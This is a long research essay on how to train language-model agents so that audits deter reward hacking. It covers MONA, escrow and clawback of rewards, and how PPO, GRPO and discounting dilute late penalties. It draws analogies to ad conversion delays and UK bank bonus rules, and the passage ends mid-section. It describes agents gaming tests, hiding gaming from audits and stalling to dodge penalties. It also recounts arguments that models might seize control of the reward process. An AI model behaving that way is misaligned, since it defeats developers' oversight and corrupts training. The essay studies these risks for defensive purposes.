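Lindner told Filan that the most useful next step would be to test MONA on realistic tasks, where developers are trying to build the best agent they can. The original team had attempted more complex tasks, but language models at the time were too hard to train over many steps. Most of the core team has since moved on to other work. Google DeepMind still included MONA in its broader safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), as a way to limit an agent's planning horizon while leaving it capable of long-term plans.

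The closest follow-up is Heath's, from March 2026. In the original Camera Dropbox experiments, the approval came from a policy that already followed the intended behaviour. Heath replaced that policy with two simple classifiers trained on examples. One estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to belong to gaming. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. A developer could similarly train a model on audited work and use it to score new actions immediately, but any gaming that the auditors had missed would then count as good work.

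In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent never gamed, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single run. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to game, so longer training could lead to either good behaviour or gaming. Heath did not test approval based on playing the task out to its end, the closest equivalent to an audit of outcomes.

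## Language-model training: the episode boundary matters more than the discount

MONA cuts the learner's horizon to a single step. Most language-model training does not discount rewards within an episode, so a reward at the end counts as much for the first token as for the last, but rewards after the episode count for nothing. An audit's ability to deter gaming therefore depends mainly on whether its verdict arrives before the episode ends.

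### One reward at the end, with no discount

According to Yang and colleagues, many set-ups give zero reward for every token except the last, which earns a single reward for the whole response, such as 1 for a correct answer. With no discount (γ = 1), every token's return equals that reward, however long the response is. Developers can leave out the discount because responses have a maximum length, which keeps the sum of rewards finite. Adding a discount would also shrink the signal that training depends on. In a response of 8,000 tokens, even γ = 0.999 would leave the first token with about 0.03% of the final reward. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) raises this objection to starting training with a discount and gradually removing it.

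Agents work in turns: in each one, the model writes a response, often with a command for a tool, and gets the result back. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEM*, a collection of training environments for such agents, that many developers treat the whole interaction as one action with one reward. This lets them use algorithms designed for single responses, and it fixes the discount factor γ at 1. The episode then covers every turn of the task. If developers instead train a chatbot on single responses, a user's complaint two messages later falls outside the episode.

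### A 50-turn task with two audits

Suppose a coding agent has 50 turns for a task. At turn 10, it can earn 0.6 for honest code or 1 for code that contains the answers to the visible tests. An audit at turn 50 catches half of all gaming and takes back the full reward. With γ = 1, the 40-turn delay doesn't reduce the weight of the clawback. Gaming therefore has an expected return of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for honest code, so training favours honest work.

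Now suppose the developers drop that audit and run a perfect one a week later, with a penalty of 1,000. By then, the training software has already updated the model using a return of 1 for gaming and 0.6 for honest work. The later audit changes neither figure unless the developers redo the update. If they add the −1,000 to whichever episode is running that week, they penalise actions that had nothing to do with the gaming. Keeping both audits would have the same effect on this update as keeping only the first.

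Developers could hold back the update until the second audit is finished, which would bring the verdict inside the episode but make training much slower. *ProCredit* trained its agents with 50 updates, and its smallest model was solving about 70% of the development tasks after six hours. With a week's wait before each update, the same run would take almost a year. Developers could avoid some of the wait by training on work from older versions of the model, but the model might have changed a great deal since then.

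The agent may also control when the episode ends. In ProCredit's set-up, an attempt ends when the model declares the task complete or after 50 turns, whichever comes first. If the audit runs only at turn 50, an agent that games the tests at turn 10 and declares the task complete at turn 11 avoids it. Developers can prevent this by running the audit whenever the attempt ends, before they calculate its return.

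### How a late penalty fades in PPO

Even with γ = 1, a penalty inside the episode can lose nearly all its force on the way back to an early action. This can happen in PPO, which trains a second model, the critic, to predict the return from each point in a response. PPO compares what happens with what the critic predicted, using a method called generalised advantage estimation:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \qquad\qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

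Here *V* is the critic's prediction and *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward at step *t*. The surprise at that step, δ<sub>*t*</sub>, is the reward plus any change in the prediction. The advantage of a token, Â<sub>*t*</sub>, is a weighted sum of the surprises from that token onwards, and it determines how strongly the update reinforces the token. Lowering λ (lambda), a number from 0 to 1, gives less weight to surprises further away. Developers do this to reduce noise, because much of what happens later in a response has nothing to do with the token.

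*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) shows how this weakens the signal from a reward at the end of a long chain of reasoning. With γ = 1, a reward at the last token, *T*, reaches token *t* multiplied by λ to the power *T* − *t*. The usual default, λ = 0.95, comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate along the way. At that setting, the signal halves about every 13.5 tokens. A penalty of 1 reaches a token 100 places earlier as about 0.006, and a token 1,000 places earlier as about 5 × 10⁻²³. If each turn of the coding task takes 500 tokens, the audit at turn 50 comes 20,000 tokens after the gaming at turn 10, and the direct signal is too small to represent in the usual computer number formats.

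Although this effect resembles discounting, lowering λ changes only how PPO estimates returns, not the returns themselves, so an accurate critic can compensate for it. Lowering γ changes which behaviour has the highest return, so even a perfect learner would give the late penalty less weight.

Suppose the agent chooses at turn 10 whether to game the tests, currently does so half the time, and receives all rewards after the audit at turn 50. Gaming earns 0.5 on average and honest work 0.6, so an accurate critic predicts 0.55 before the choice. The prediction drops to 0.5 as soon as the agent writes in the test answers, or rises to 0.6 as soon as it writes honest code. These changes of −0.05 and +0.05 occur at the choice itself, so they count in full at any λ. The audit later shows only whether this particular agent was lucky, so training loses nothing on average if a low λ shrinks the audit's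 effect on the update at turn 10.

An inaccurate critic does not help in this way. If it predicts 0.55 in both cases, the choice produces no prediction error, and at λ = 0.95 the signal from the late verdict is too weak to compensate. The outcome is worse if developers introduce the audit partway through training. The critic may still predict 1 for gaming, as it did before the audit, and PPO would then reinforce gaming until the critic's predictions reflected the penalty.

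Critics in language-model training are often inaccurate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether a standard critic could tell if a stretch of mathematical reasoning had made success more or less likely. They estimated the true chance of success at points along each response by having the model finish from each point up to 128 times. The critic got the direction of change right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. In one response, a false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's prediction rose slightly. The researchers then designed a critic that adds up a contribution from each token instead of judging every point afresh. It improved the trained models' scores, but in a controlled comparison it got the direction right only about 53% of the time. A critic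 this inaccurate would be a poor substitute for the audit result.

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a "tail effect", in which the critic could distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning only near the end of a response. In an audited task, such a critic might recognise a gamed solution just before the verdict, thousands of tokens after the decision to game. The paper describes γ = λ = 1 as the standard setting for reasoning tasks with a single final reward. With this setting, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel out, so each token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that token. A penalty of 1 therefore lowers the advantage of every earlier token by 1.

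Yuan and colleagues kept the lower noise of λ = 0.95 without losing the late signal by using λ = 1 to train the critic and 0.95 to update the policy. The final reward then reaches the critic's training targets undiminished at every position, and the critic's predictions carry that signal to the policy. They also trained the critic on responses from a fixed model before using it to update the policy. The two changes raised PPO's score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 5.6 to 49.0. A developer with an audit could similarly train the critic on audited work first, so that it already predicts penalties when the policy begins to learn.

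### Group-based methods give every token the same credit

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the most widely used alternatives to PPO, has no critic. The model attempts the same task several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token of the attempt. The reward therefore doesn't fade for tokens that came long before it.

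In the coding task, suppose a group has eight attempts, four honest and four gamed. With no audit, honest attempts earn a reward of 0.6 and gamed ones earn 1, so their advantages are −1 and +1. Now suppose an audit at turn 50 catches two of the gamed attempts and cuts their rewards to 0. The advantages become +0.14 for the honest attempts, −1.54 for the two caught, and +1.26 for the two missed. The gamed attempts' advantages now average −0.14, so the update favours honest work, though it still strongly reinforces the two gamed attempts that the audit missed.

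GRPO also removes the difference between clawback and escrow within an episode, because it uses only the episode's total reward. An agent that receives 1 at turn 10 and loses it at turn 50 has the same total as an agent that never receives it. Correcting the original reward before the update gives the same total too. The choice of method matters when developers assign credit turn by turn with a discount, or when the verdict comes after the update.

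Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of a larger penalty. If the developers raise the penalty from 1 to 100, the advantage of an attempt that the audit caught falls only from −1.54 to −1.73. The advantage of an honest attempt changes more, rising from 0.14 to 0.57, but raising the penalty beyond 100 adds almost nothing.

The problem is more serious when the model already games the tests every time. If the audit catches all eight attempts, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage, so the model learns nothing. If the audit catches four, those four get −1 and the others +1. When detection is random, these updates cancel out on average. But if the four that escaped had hidden the gaming better, training reinforces the hiding. Under GRPO, an audit can steer the model towards honest work only if the group includes some honest attempts.

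GRPO also gives every step in an attempt the same credit. If an agent does good work for 49 turns and games the tests in one, all 50 turns get the same penalty. Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back to the Definition* that failed attempts often contain useful steps and successful ones contain mistakes. Their method merges attempts that pass through the same situation and estimates how well the agent does from there on average. If several attempts reached the point where the test answers were in the code, the method could pool their audit results and assign the blame to the step that led there. It beat GRPO by more than 20 percentage points on the household tasks of ALFWorld, though none of those tasks involved an audit.

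None of these papers tests a clawback. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) has the closest experiment, which trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules. The automatic checker accepted correct answers and a particular kind of hack equally. At the start, 30% of the model's training examples were correct answers, 30% were hacks, and the rest were answers the checker would reject. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. When training included random audits of accepted answers and a correction based on the results, correct answers became more common and hacks less common, even when each accepted answer had only a 25% chance of being audited. This supports using partial audits inside the training loop, but the experiment varied how many answers were audited and did not test delayed verdicts.

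### What a discount does to agents

Developers of multi-turn agents sometimes set γ below 1, but they usually apply it per turn, which is much milder than applying it per token. *Turn-PPO* (2025) found that γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 worked well and were stable on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Yao and colleagues also used γ = 0.99. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) discounts later turns to reflect the order in which they occur.

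ProCredit provides the clearest evidence that discounting later rewards reduces task completion. Its agents carried out tasks across several apps, such as changing one alarm and disabling the others. After every turn, the software reran the checks that decided whether the task was complete and rewarded the turn for any increase in the share passed. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1, which removes the discount, increased the share of tasks completed by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. With the largest model, the same change raised completion from 57% to 74% for GiGPO, an older method that uses 0.95 by default.

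ProCredit attributes the loss to what it calls a length tax. Suppose an agent adds a turn that changes nothing. All later rewards then arrive one turn later, and the return of every earlier turn changes by

$$\Delta G_t = -(1-\gamma)\,D_t$$

where *D*<sub>*t*</sub> is the discounted value of the rewards still to come. At γ = 0.95, each extra turn costs 5% of that value, whether the turn was wasted or spent checking the work. At γ = 1, it costs nothing. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model used 24 turns on average with the discount and 31 without it, and its success rate was 10% with the discount and 19% without. The smallest model saved about three turns on easy tasks with almost no loss.

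Penalizing length is sometimes useful. In one of GEM's games, a model guesses a number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the answer is higher or lower. The quickest strategy is to halve the range each time, which takes about 5.6 guesses. Liu and colleagues found that lower values of γ moved the model towards this strategy. Extra guesses in that game are wasted, but extra turns on a hard programming task may include the tests that would reveal a mistake.

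As in the numerical model, a discount favours gaming that takes fewer steps than honest work. At γ = 0.95, ten extra turns of checking before the final reward cut the value of an honest agent's earlier turns by 40%.

The tax reverses for an agent that has already collected its reward and faces only a possible penalty. *D*<sub>*t*</sub> is then negative, so an extra turn raises the return and the agent gains by stalling. At γ = 0.95, an expected penalty of 0.5 four turns away counts as 0.41, just enough to outweigh a gain of 0.4 from gaming. If the agent can add one idle turn before the audit, the penalty counts as 0.39 and no longer deters. Running the audit at the end of the attempt prevents the agent from escaping it by finishing early, but the agent can still delay the audit, and discounting gives it a reason to. Setting γ to 1 removes that incentive.

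ProCredit's rewards include something close to a clawback, although the paper does not present it as one. A turn that breaks a previously passed check gets a negative reward. In a task with three checks, each is worth about 0.17. If an agent passes a check and breaks it ten turns later, the two rewards cancel in the return of the turn that passed it when γ = 1. When γ = 0.95, about 0.07 remains, so training slightly reinforces progress that did not last. The checks measure completion and cannot reveal gaming, but the same arithmetic would apply to an audit that withdrew credit.

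The table shows how much weight the verdict at turn 50 carries for the action at turn 10 under different settings, assuming 500 tokens per turn. The direct weight is how much of the verdict's own signal remains at turn 10.

| Training set-up | Direct weight | Weight with an accurate critic |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO over the whole attempt | 1 | No critic |
| PPO over tokens, γ = 1, λ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO over tokens, γ = 1, λ = 0.95 | Practically 0 | 1 |
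| PPO over turns, γ = 0.99, λ = 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Returns over turns, γ = 0.95, no λ | 0.13 | No critic |

The audit a week later has a weight of 0 in every row. Within the episode, developers can recover most of a late signal by changing γ or λ, training a better critic, or measuring distance in turns instead of tokens. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) supports measuring in turns. On search tasks, a version of PPO that spread credit across turns and gave every token in a turn the same amount beat ordinary token-level PPO on all six measures. Reducing λ to 0.60 per turn lowered performance, apparently because useful credit no longer reached earlier turns, though the test had only one run per setting.

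### Carrying credit into the next episode

Developers can also move the boundary itself. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, introduced a method called LAMER that deliberately lets the results of later episodes affect the training of earlier ones. An agent gets up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and starts again with that reflection and the record of the failed attempt in its context. The return for an action in episode *n* is

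$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

The first term is the ordinary return within the episode. The sum adds the returns of later episodes, discounted by a separate factor, γ<sub>traj</sub>, per episode. By default γ<sub>traj</sub> is 0.6, so the next episode counts at 60% and the one after at 36%.

Jiang and colleagues wanted agents to explore, and the results suggest that the agents did. With a model of 4 billion parameters, LAMER solved 44% of Minesweeper games on the first attempt, compared with 52% for the best ordinary method, but 74% within three attempts, compared with 55%. On WebShop, it also did worse on the first attempt and better by the last. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it was slightly ahead from the start. Avoiding a clawback in a later episode requires the same trade as in Minesweeper and WebShop, since the agent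 has to give up a gain now to avoid a loss next time.

Suppose an audit result arrives at the start of the next episode, with the same gain of 0.4 from gaming and the same expected penalty of 0.5. At γ<sub>traj</sub> = 0.6, the penalty counts as 0.3, so gaming still yields a net gain. The developers would need to raise the penalty from 1 to more than 1.33, or to more than 2.22 if the result came two episodes later. At γ<sub>traj</sub> = 0.9, the original penalty would deter gaming after a delay of one episode and, just barely, after two. Performance was best at around 0.9 for Minesweeper but 0.6 for Sokoban and WebShop, so a developer might have to choose between a better agent and a stronger deterrent. In the button problem, where the later loss is ten times the gain, the default of 0.6 would be more than enough to deter gaming.

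LAMER would have to be changed before it could apply a clawback, because it ends the series of attempts at the first success, and gaming looks like success. An agent that gamed the tests in its first attempt would have no second episode in which to lose the reward. Developers would have to continue the series after an apparent success and include the audit result in a later episode. They would also have to keep the penalty within the series that contained the gaming. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, episodes were linked by accident, and a loss could fall on a different learner.

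The method also gives an agent a reason to influence the later episode in which the audit takes place, an incentive that MONA removes. Penalties that arrive after the third episode still don't count. The software has to finish all three episodes before it can calculate the returns, which already made training take about twice as long as usual in Jiang and colleagues' tests. To include a verdict that arrives a week later, the whole series would have to wait a week for it.

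## Editing the original reward after an audit

LAMER makes a late penalty count against earlier actions by adding rewards from later episodes to the return. A retroactive edit instead corrects the original reward, so the delay no longer affects the return. But the model has usually changed by the time the audit is finished, so the developers are working with records of an older version.

### From the stored action to the update

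The procedure has four steps:

1. When the agent acts, the training software stores the situation, the action, the provisional reward and the probability that the policy gave the action. For a language model, this means the text before the response, the response itself and the probability of each token.
2. The auditors examine the work.
3. When they report, the software replaces the provisional reward in the record with the corrected one.
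4. The software runs the update for that action. If it has already run the update with the provisional reward, it has to make up the difference.

Suppose developers treat Codex's whole session on the C compiler as one action and train on a myopic objective. The update for the lookup table is the recorded reward times the direction that makes the table more probable. The edit changes the recorded reward from 0.97 to 0. The calculation includes no later reward, so setting γ to 0 does not change it. The learner needs no foresight because the software has already applied the audit's verdict to the reward for that action.

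If each command in the session is its own step, the auditors also have to work out which steps were at fault. Under a myopic objective, editing the last step's reward would not change the reward for an earlier gamed step.

### Holding the update back or correcting it later

If developers delay the update until the audit is complete, the provisional reward never reinforces gaming. But training then either slows drastically or continues on other tasks, in which case developers apply the delayed update to a model that has since changed.

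The alternative is to update immediately and correct later. The correction has to equal the difference between the right update and the one already made. Suppose the baseline, the usual return in that situation, is 0.5. The first update pushed the model towards the lookup table with a strength of 0.97 − 0.5, or 0.47. With the right reward of 0, the strength would have been −0.5, so the software has to apply a correction of −0.97. If it just adds the corrected record to the training data, it applies only −0.5, which brings the total to −0.03 and leaves the model roughly where it started. The correction is the same amount as the clawback, but the software attaches it to the stored action instead of whatever the agent is doing when the audit result arrives.

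Even then, the correction is approximate, because the direction that makes an action less probable depends on the model's current parameters. An exact correction would require restoring a copy of the model from before the first update and repeating all the training since. That would take a lot of compute, and much of the later training data came from a model that the wrong reward had already influenced.

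### Stale records and habits that spread

Policy-gradient methods normally train a model on its own recent behaviour. To use an old record, developers can multiply its update by a weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(A \mid S)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(A \mid S)}$$

The importance weight of a recorded action is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. If an agent used to game 10% of the time and now games 90% of the time, each old record of gaming gets a weight of nine and each old record of honest behavior gets a weight of one-ninth.

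For long responses, the weights become erratic because the software multiplies together one ratio for each token. A 1,000-token response gets a weight of about 21,000 if every token has become 1% more probable, and about 0.00004 if every token has become 1% less probable. The weights also can't correct for gaming that is missing from the old records. If the agent has since found a better trick, correcting the old one may not affect it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* warns that a correction's effect can weaken or even reverse as the policy shifts, however accurate the audits are.

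Gaming also spread quickly in that paper's experiment. Over 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, it grew from 56% to 98% of the responses that the automatic checker accepted. Each run used only 320 responses. The share of all responses that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. If every prompt had the same chance of a correct response, about 95% of groups of eight would have included at least one correct response at the start, but only 16% at the end. An audit of new work after round 20 would therefore usually find no honest attempt for GRPO to reinforce.

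Stored groups from the first round would still include honest attempts, but the weights would shrink those attempts to about 7% of their original influence on average and raise gamed ones to about 2.5 times theirs. A developer might prefer to train on the honest examples at full weight, accepting that the update no longer matches what the current model does.

### Late purchases and refunds

Advertising companies have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade. They predict how likely a user is to click on an ad or buy the product, and they retrain their models continually because campaigns and audiences change. But a purchase can come days after a click, and until then a user who will buy looks the same in the data as one who never will.

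*Follow the Prophet* (2021) reviews the early solutions. Olivier Chapelle modelled the usual delay before a purchase, so that a recent click with no purchase counted as undecided. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, weighted the examples to correct for purchases that had not happened yet. According to *Follow the Prophet*, such methods are hard to use when a model updates continuously.

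*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) describes how Twitter handled late clicks on video ads. In internal tests, even a five-minute delay in updating the model could badly hurt its performance. Twitter therefore labelled every ad view "no click" immediately and added a second copy labelled "click" if the user clicked later.

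The extra copies distort the data. If users click on 20 of 100 ads, the training data contains 100 negative examples and 20 positive ones, a click rate of 16.7% instead of 20%. Ktena and colleagues corrected this by weighting positive examples by 1 + *p* and negative ones by (1 − *p*)(1 + *p*), where *p* is the model's estimate of the click rate. At *p* = 0.2, the positives count as 24 and the negatives as 96, which restores the true rate. In a week-long test on live traffic, this raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 55% over training on the same data without weights.

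They also tried a method similar to applying the −0.97. For every late click, it made the usual update towards "click" and a second update to offset the earlier one towards "no click". It matched the weighted method on stored data. On live traffic it raised revenue by 37% but became unstable within two days. A likely reason is that its loss has no lower limit, so the model can always reduce the loss by becoming more certain about ads users clicked.

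A late negative reward carries a similar risk. If the software keeps applying it to a stored action at full strength, it keeps lowering that action's probability even after the agent has stopped taking it. The weight *w* prevents this because it shrinks as the action becomes less probable.

Refunds resemble audits more than clicks do, because they turn an apparent success into a failure. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) released data on 41 million ad clicks in the Taobao shopping app, with the times of any purchases and refunds. The sample deliberately included many users who often ask for refunds. The task was to predict which clicks would lead to a purchase that the user kept. Users had three days to buy and three more to ask for a refund.

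Luo and colleagues measured how much of the gap in ranking accuracy each method closed between a model that was never updated after its initial training and an ideal model trained on final labels with no delay. Waiting for final labels closed 42% of the gap. Adding late labels as they arrived closed 59%, and doing so while also weighting the examples closed 64%. Their own method closed 81%. It waited about 15 minutes for a purchase, and again for a refund, before entering a label. It then added late corrections and weighted examples by how likely their labels were to change.

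These figures favour updating early and correcting later, but the comparison is not entirely fair to waiting because the model that waited also updated only once a day, while the others updated continuously. A short wait did improve accuracy, which was highest at about 70 minutes for purchases but fell after about 15 minutes for refunds. For audits, this suggests running checks that take minutes before the first update and using retroactive edits for checks that take weeks.

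A forecast can also stand in for the real label until it arrives. In *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to correct the labels of users who had not bought anything yet. Developers could train a classifier on past audits and include its forecast in the provisional reward. The later edit would then be smaller, although the agent might learn to game the classifier.

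Updating early is riskier for an agent than the results from advertising suggest. A wrong label makes an ad predictor less accurate until the correction arrives, but a wrong reward makes an agent game more often, so its next batch of training data includes more gaming.

### Audit results inside the update

Two experiments with language models used audit results directly in training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* calls its method projected audit correction. The model had to produce 12 digits, but the checker tested only the last two. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one wrong digit earlier, so copying the hint earned the full reward.

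In each round, the correction uses an audit of a random share of the accepted responses. From the results, the software estimates which direction of change in the model's parameters would make gaming more common, then moves them the opposite way. If only a quarter of the responses are audited, the software counts each case of gaming it finds four times to account for those it missed. As an edit to the reward, this would mean changing the reward for a caught response from 1 to −3. The average reward for gaming would then be 0, because three-quarters of gamed responses would keep a reward of 1 and a quarter would get −3. Only cancelling the reward for caught responses would leave an average of 0.75.

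Moving away from gaming can also make correct answers less common, because both depend on the same parameters. The method therefore adjusts the direction before using it:

$$v = \hat{h} - \frac{\hat{g}^{\top}\hat{h}}{\lVert \hat{g} \rVert^2}\,\hat{g}$$

Here *ĥ* is the estimated direction that makes gaming more common, and *ĝ* is the one that makes acceptance more common. Subtracting the second term removes the part of *ĥ* that would change the acceptance rate. A small step that reduces gaming must therefore increase correct answers by the same amount, because every accepted response is either gamed or correct.

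When every accepted response was audited, 97.2% of test responses were correct. Auditing only a quarter of them lowered this to 95.2% and cut the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72. A simpler version without the projection did just as well by the end, with 98.4% correct under full auditing, but it improved more slowly, reaching 66% after five rounds compared with 85% with the projection. Most of the final benefit therefore came from the audit results themselves. The paper also proves that no method relying only on the checker's verdicts can guarantee to reduce gaming without losing correct answers, because the same verdicts are consistent with different sets of accepted answers being correct.

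In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an auditor together with the model it audits. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the solver, wrote a program or declined to answer. Another copy, the auditor, read the program and either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let it pass. The software then ran the auditor's test and a set of reference tests, and rewarded the two models according to the combined result. For instance, a wrong program that the auditor caught could earn a different reward from one it missed.

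In the simplified theory, misbehaviour stops increasing the solver's expected reward when the audit rate reaches the extra gain from misbehaving divided by the difference between the reward for good work and the penalty for getting caught. With a gain of 0.4 and a difference of 1, the auditor must check 40% of the work, the same threshold as for a clawback with no delay. A harsher penalty lowers this rate. But when the solver behaves well, the auditor has little to catch. If the auditor is also penalised for each check, training then discourages checking, and misbehaviour again brings more reward than good work.

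Agarwal and colleagues therefore used an outer program that switched between eight sets of rewards during training, based on how well each had worked on separate problems. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all the solver's responses. With the same kind of auditor but fixed rewards, the figure stayed at about 60%, so adding an audit was not enough by itself. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, the solver trained with changing rewards answered wrongly 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward versions. It also declined to answer more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run, and the experiment counted all wrong programs without separating out gaming.

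Neither experiment varied the delay. In both, the audit result arrived before any update had changed the model that produced the work. This resembles holding the update back for the audit, but without the wait. Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with results that arrive many updates later, which would show how much of the benefit remains when the data is stale.

### Simulating the outcome instead of waiting

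Developers can avoid waiting for a later check if they can simulate what it would find. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It studies chatbots that give advice, mainly to shoppers. Only the chatbot can see each product's features, so it can earn a good rating by describing a product as better than it is, which the shopper discovers only after buying it.

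In the main experiments, a large language model played the shopper and chose what to buy. Under ordinary training, it rated the chatbot right after the conversation. Under hindsight simulation, it saw whether the product met the shopper's needs before rating the chatbot. The rating then served as the reward for the original conversation.

As one chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the shopper's satisfaction rose while the real value of the shopper's purchases fell. That chatbot said two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said none of the options had it.

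Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people, one with ordinary training and one trained with hindsight. Immediately after the conversation, their average ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once people learned what they had bought, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Of the buyers, 64% regretted their purchase after using the first chatbot, compared with 23% after using the second.

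The method depends on keeping the simulated outcome independent of the chatbot's claims. A chatbot can persuade a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, but it cannot change the resolution the simulator reveals. If the chatbot could influence the simulator, training could reward it for doing so, as happened when MONA based approval on a frozen model's decisions.

The shopping simulation was also easy to get right because the researchers had a table of every product's features. A simulated audit of a C compiler would have to predict which programs the compiler would fail on, and would catch only the kinds of gaming that the audit's designers or the simulating model could anticipate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that unfold over many stages. A real audit would still be needed to find what the simulated one missed.

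### How late edits lengthen the horizon

Editing a reward retroactively affects even a learner that considers only its immediate reward. But if developers do this routinely, they may train models to look much further ahead. This concern came up in a 2022 online exchange about how ordinary training could lead to an AI takeover.

One participant expected developers to edit rewards retroactively as a routine part of training. They could give a best-guess reward after an hour and revise it as more information came in, which would make the model more capable and help it pass safety tests. Training would then favour actions whose reward was high after all the revisions. This would discourage a model from fooling whoever was rating it at the time, because a more careful auditor might later catch the deception.

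The same participant argued that a model that understood this policy would accept a low reward now if it expected a higher one after later revisions. Such a model might also take a series of poorly rewarded actions to gain control of the data centre, where it could set its own rewards for the episode. Late edits would therefore discourage small deceptions but might favour models that would try to take over the reward process.

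The other participant objected that this assumes the model values reward itself. A model might instead come to value what the rewards had encouraged, such as not hurting people, and would then have no interest in changing the numbers. The first participant answered that the argument also covers a model that wants something reward leads to, such as more copies of itself, or one that has a distant goal it must survive to achieve. The objector accepted that late edits would teach models to value longer-term things, but doubted that these would be dangerous, since they might just be long-term versions of wanting to make people happy.

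How far the argument applies to audits depends partly on what the auditors examine. Carlsmith's incentivised episode lasts for as long as later consequences can affect the update. If an audit three weeks later judges the results of an action, the incentivised episode is three weeks long, even if γ is 0 and the session lasted an hour. If the auditors instead judge a stored copy of the work, an agent has fewer ways to benefit from planning ahead. Little that happens in those three weeks can change the verdict, apart from interference with the auditors or their tools. Training would still reinforce an action that prepared such interference, because the action would earn a higher final reward.

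In Carlsmith's example, training on month-long episodes puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the month ends. But a model that wanted reward within the month would have reason to support an attempt to seize the reward process if it could yield reward before the month ended.

Carlsmith also thinks that longer episodes make goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained on longer episodes would be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so training would have less to add to make it a long-term schemer. Carlsmith has a vaguer intuition that a model trained to care about the next month is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about the next five minutes, but is unsure how to justify it.

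Simulating the outcome does not clearly avoid this problem. Carlsmith discusses developers who score short episodes by their predicted long-term results, roughly as hindsight simulation does. If this teaches the model to care about those results, its goals extend beyond the episode, and the episode's length doesn't limit how far. Predictions may also be less precise than real outcomes. For example, an evaluator might correctly predict that a plan will make a company successful in three years but miss the harm it will do to others. Training would then reward goals equally whether or not they take the harm into account.

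Developers might not need models with long-term goals. Carlsmith argues that much AI safety research, such as finding bugs or running short experiments, needs only models that care about a reward that arrives soon, provided that supervisors can recognise good work. Such a model could also help with a long project if supervisors rewarded each good next step, as in MONA.

Developers have little need to edit the reward later if supervisors can judge each step when the model proposes it. But a supervisor who relied on the visible tests would have approved Codex's lookup table.

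## Deferred bonuses and delayed punishment: evidence from people

Banks also pay for work before they can check it properly. A loan can look profitable for years before the borrower defaults, by which time the person who approved it has collected several bonuses. Regulators therefore make banks hold back part of many bonuses, which is a form of escrow, and sometimes recover money they have already paid, which is a clawback.

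### Bonus rules for British bankers

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets the UK rules. The main ones cover "material risk takers", staff whose work can significantly affect a bank's risks. Small banks are exempt from most of these rules. Risk takers are also exempt from the deferral rules if they earn £660,000 or less in total and no more than 33% of that is bonuses and other variable pay.

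Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration* rules, a bank must defer at least 40% of a risk taker's bonus over at least four years, and cannot release it faster than in equal instalments. For bonuses of £660,000 or more, the minimum is 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest. Of a £1 million bonus, a bank can therefore pay £532,000 immediately and must defer £468,000, which it can release at £117,000 a year. At least half of the whole bonus must be in shares or similar instruments.

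Bankers call a cut to deferred pay before its release "malus". It corresponds to cancelling an escrowed reward, while "clawback" means the same as in AI training. The two have different periods and triggers:

| | Malus | Clawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum period | 4 years, as instalments fall due | 7 years from the award, which the bank can extend to 10 for senior managers during an investigation |
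| Reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error | Yes | Yes |
| Material failure of risk management | Yes | Yes |
| Material downturn in the bank's or unit's finances | Yes | No |

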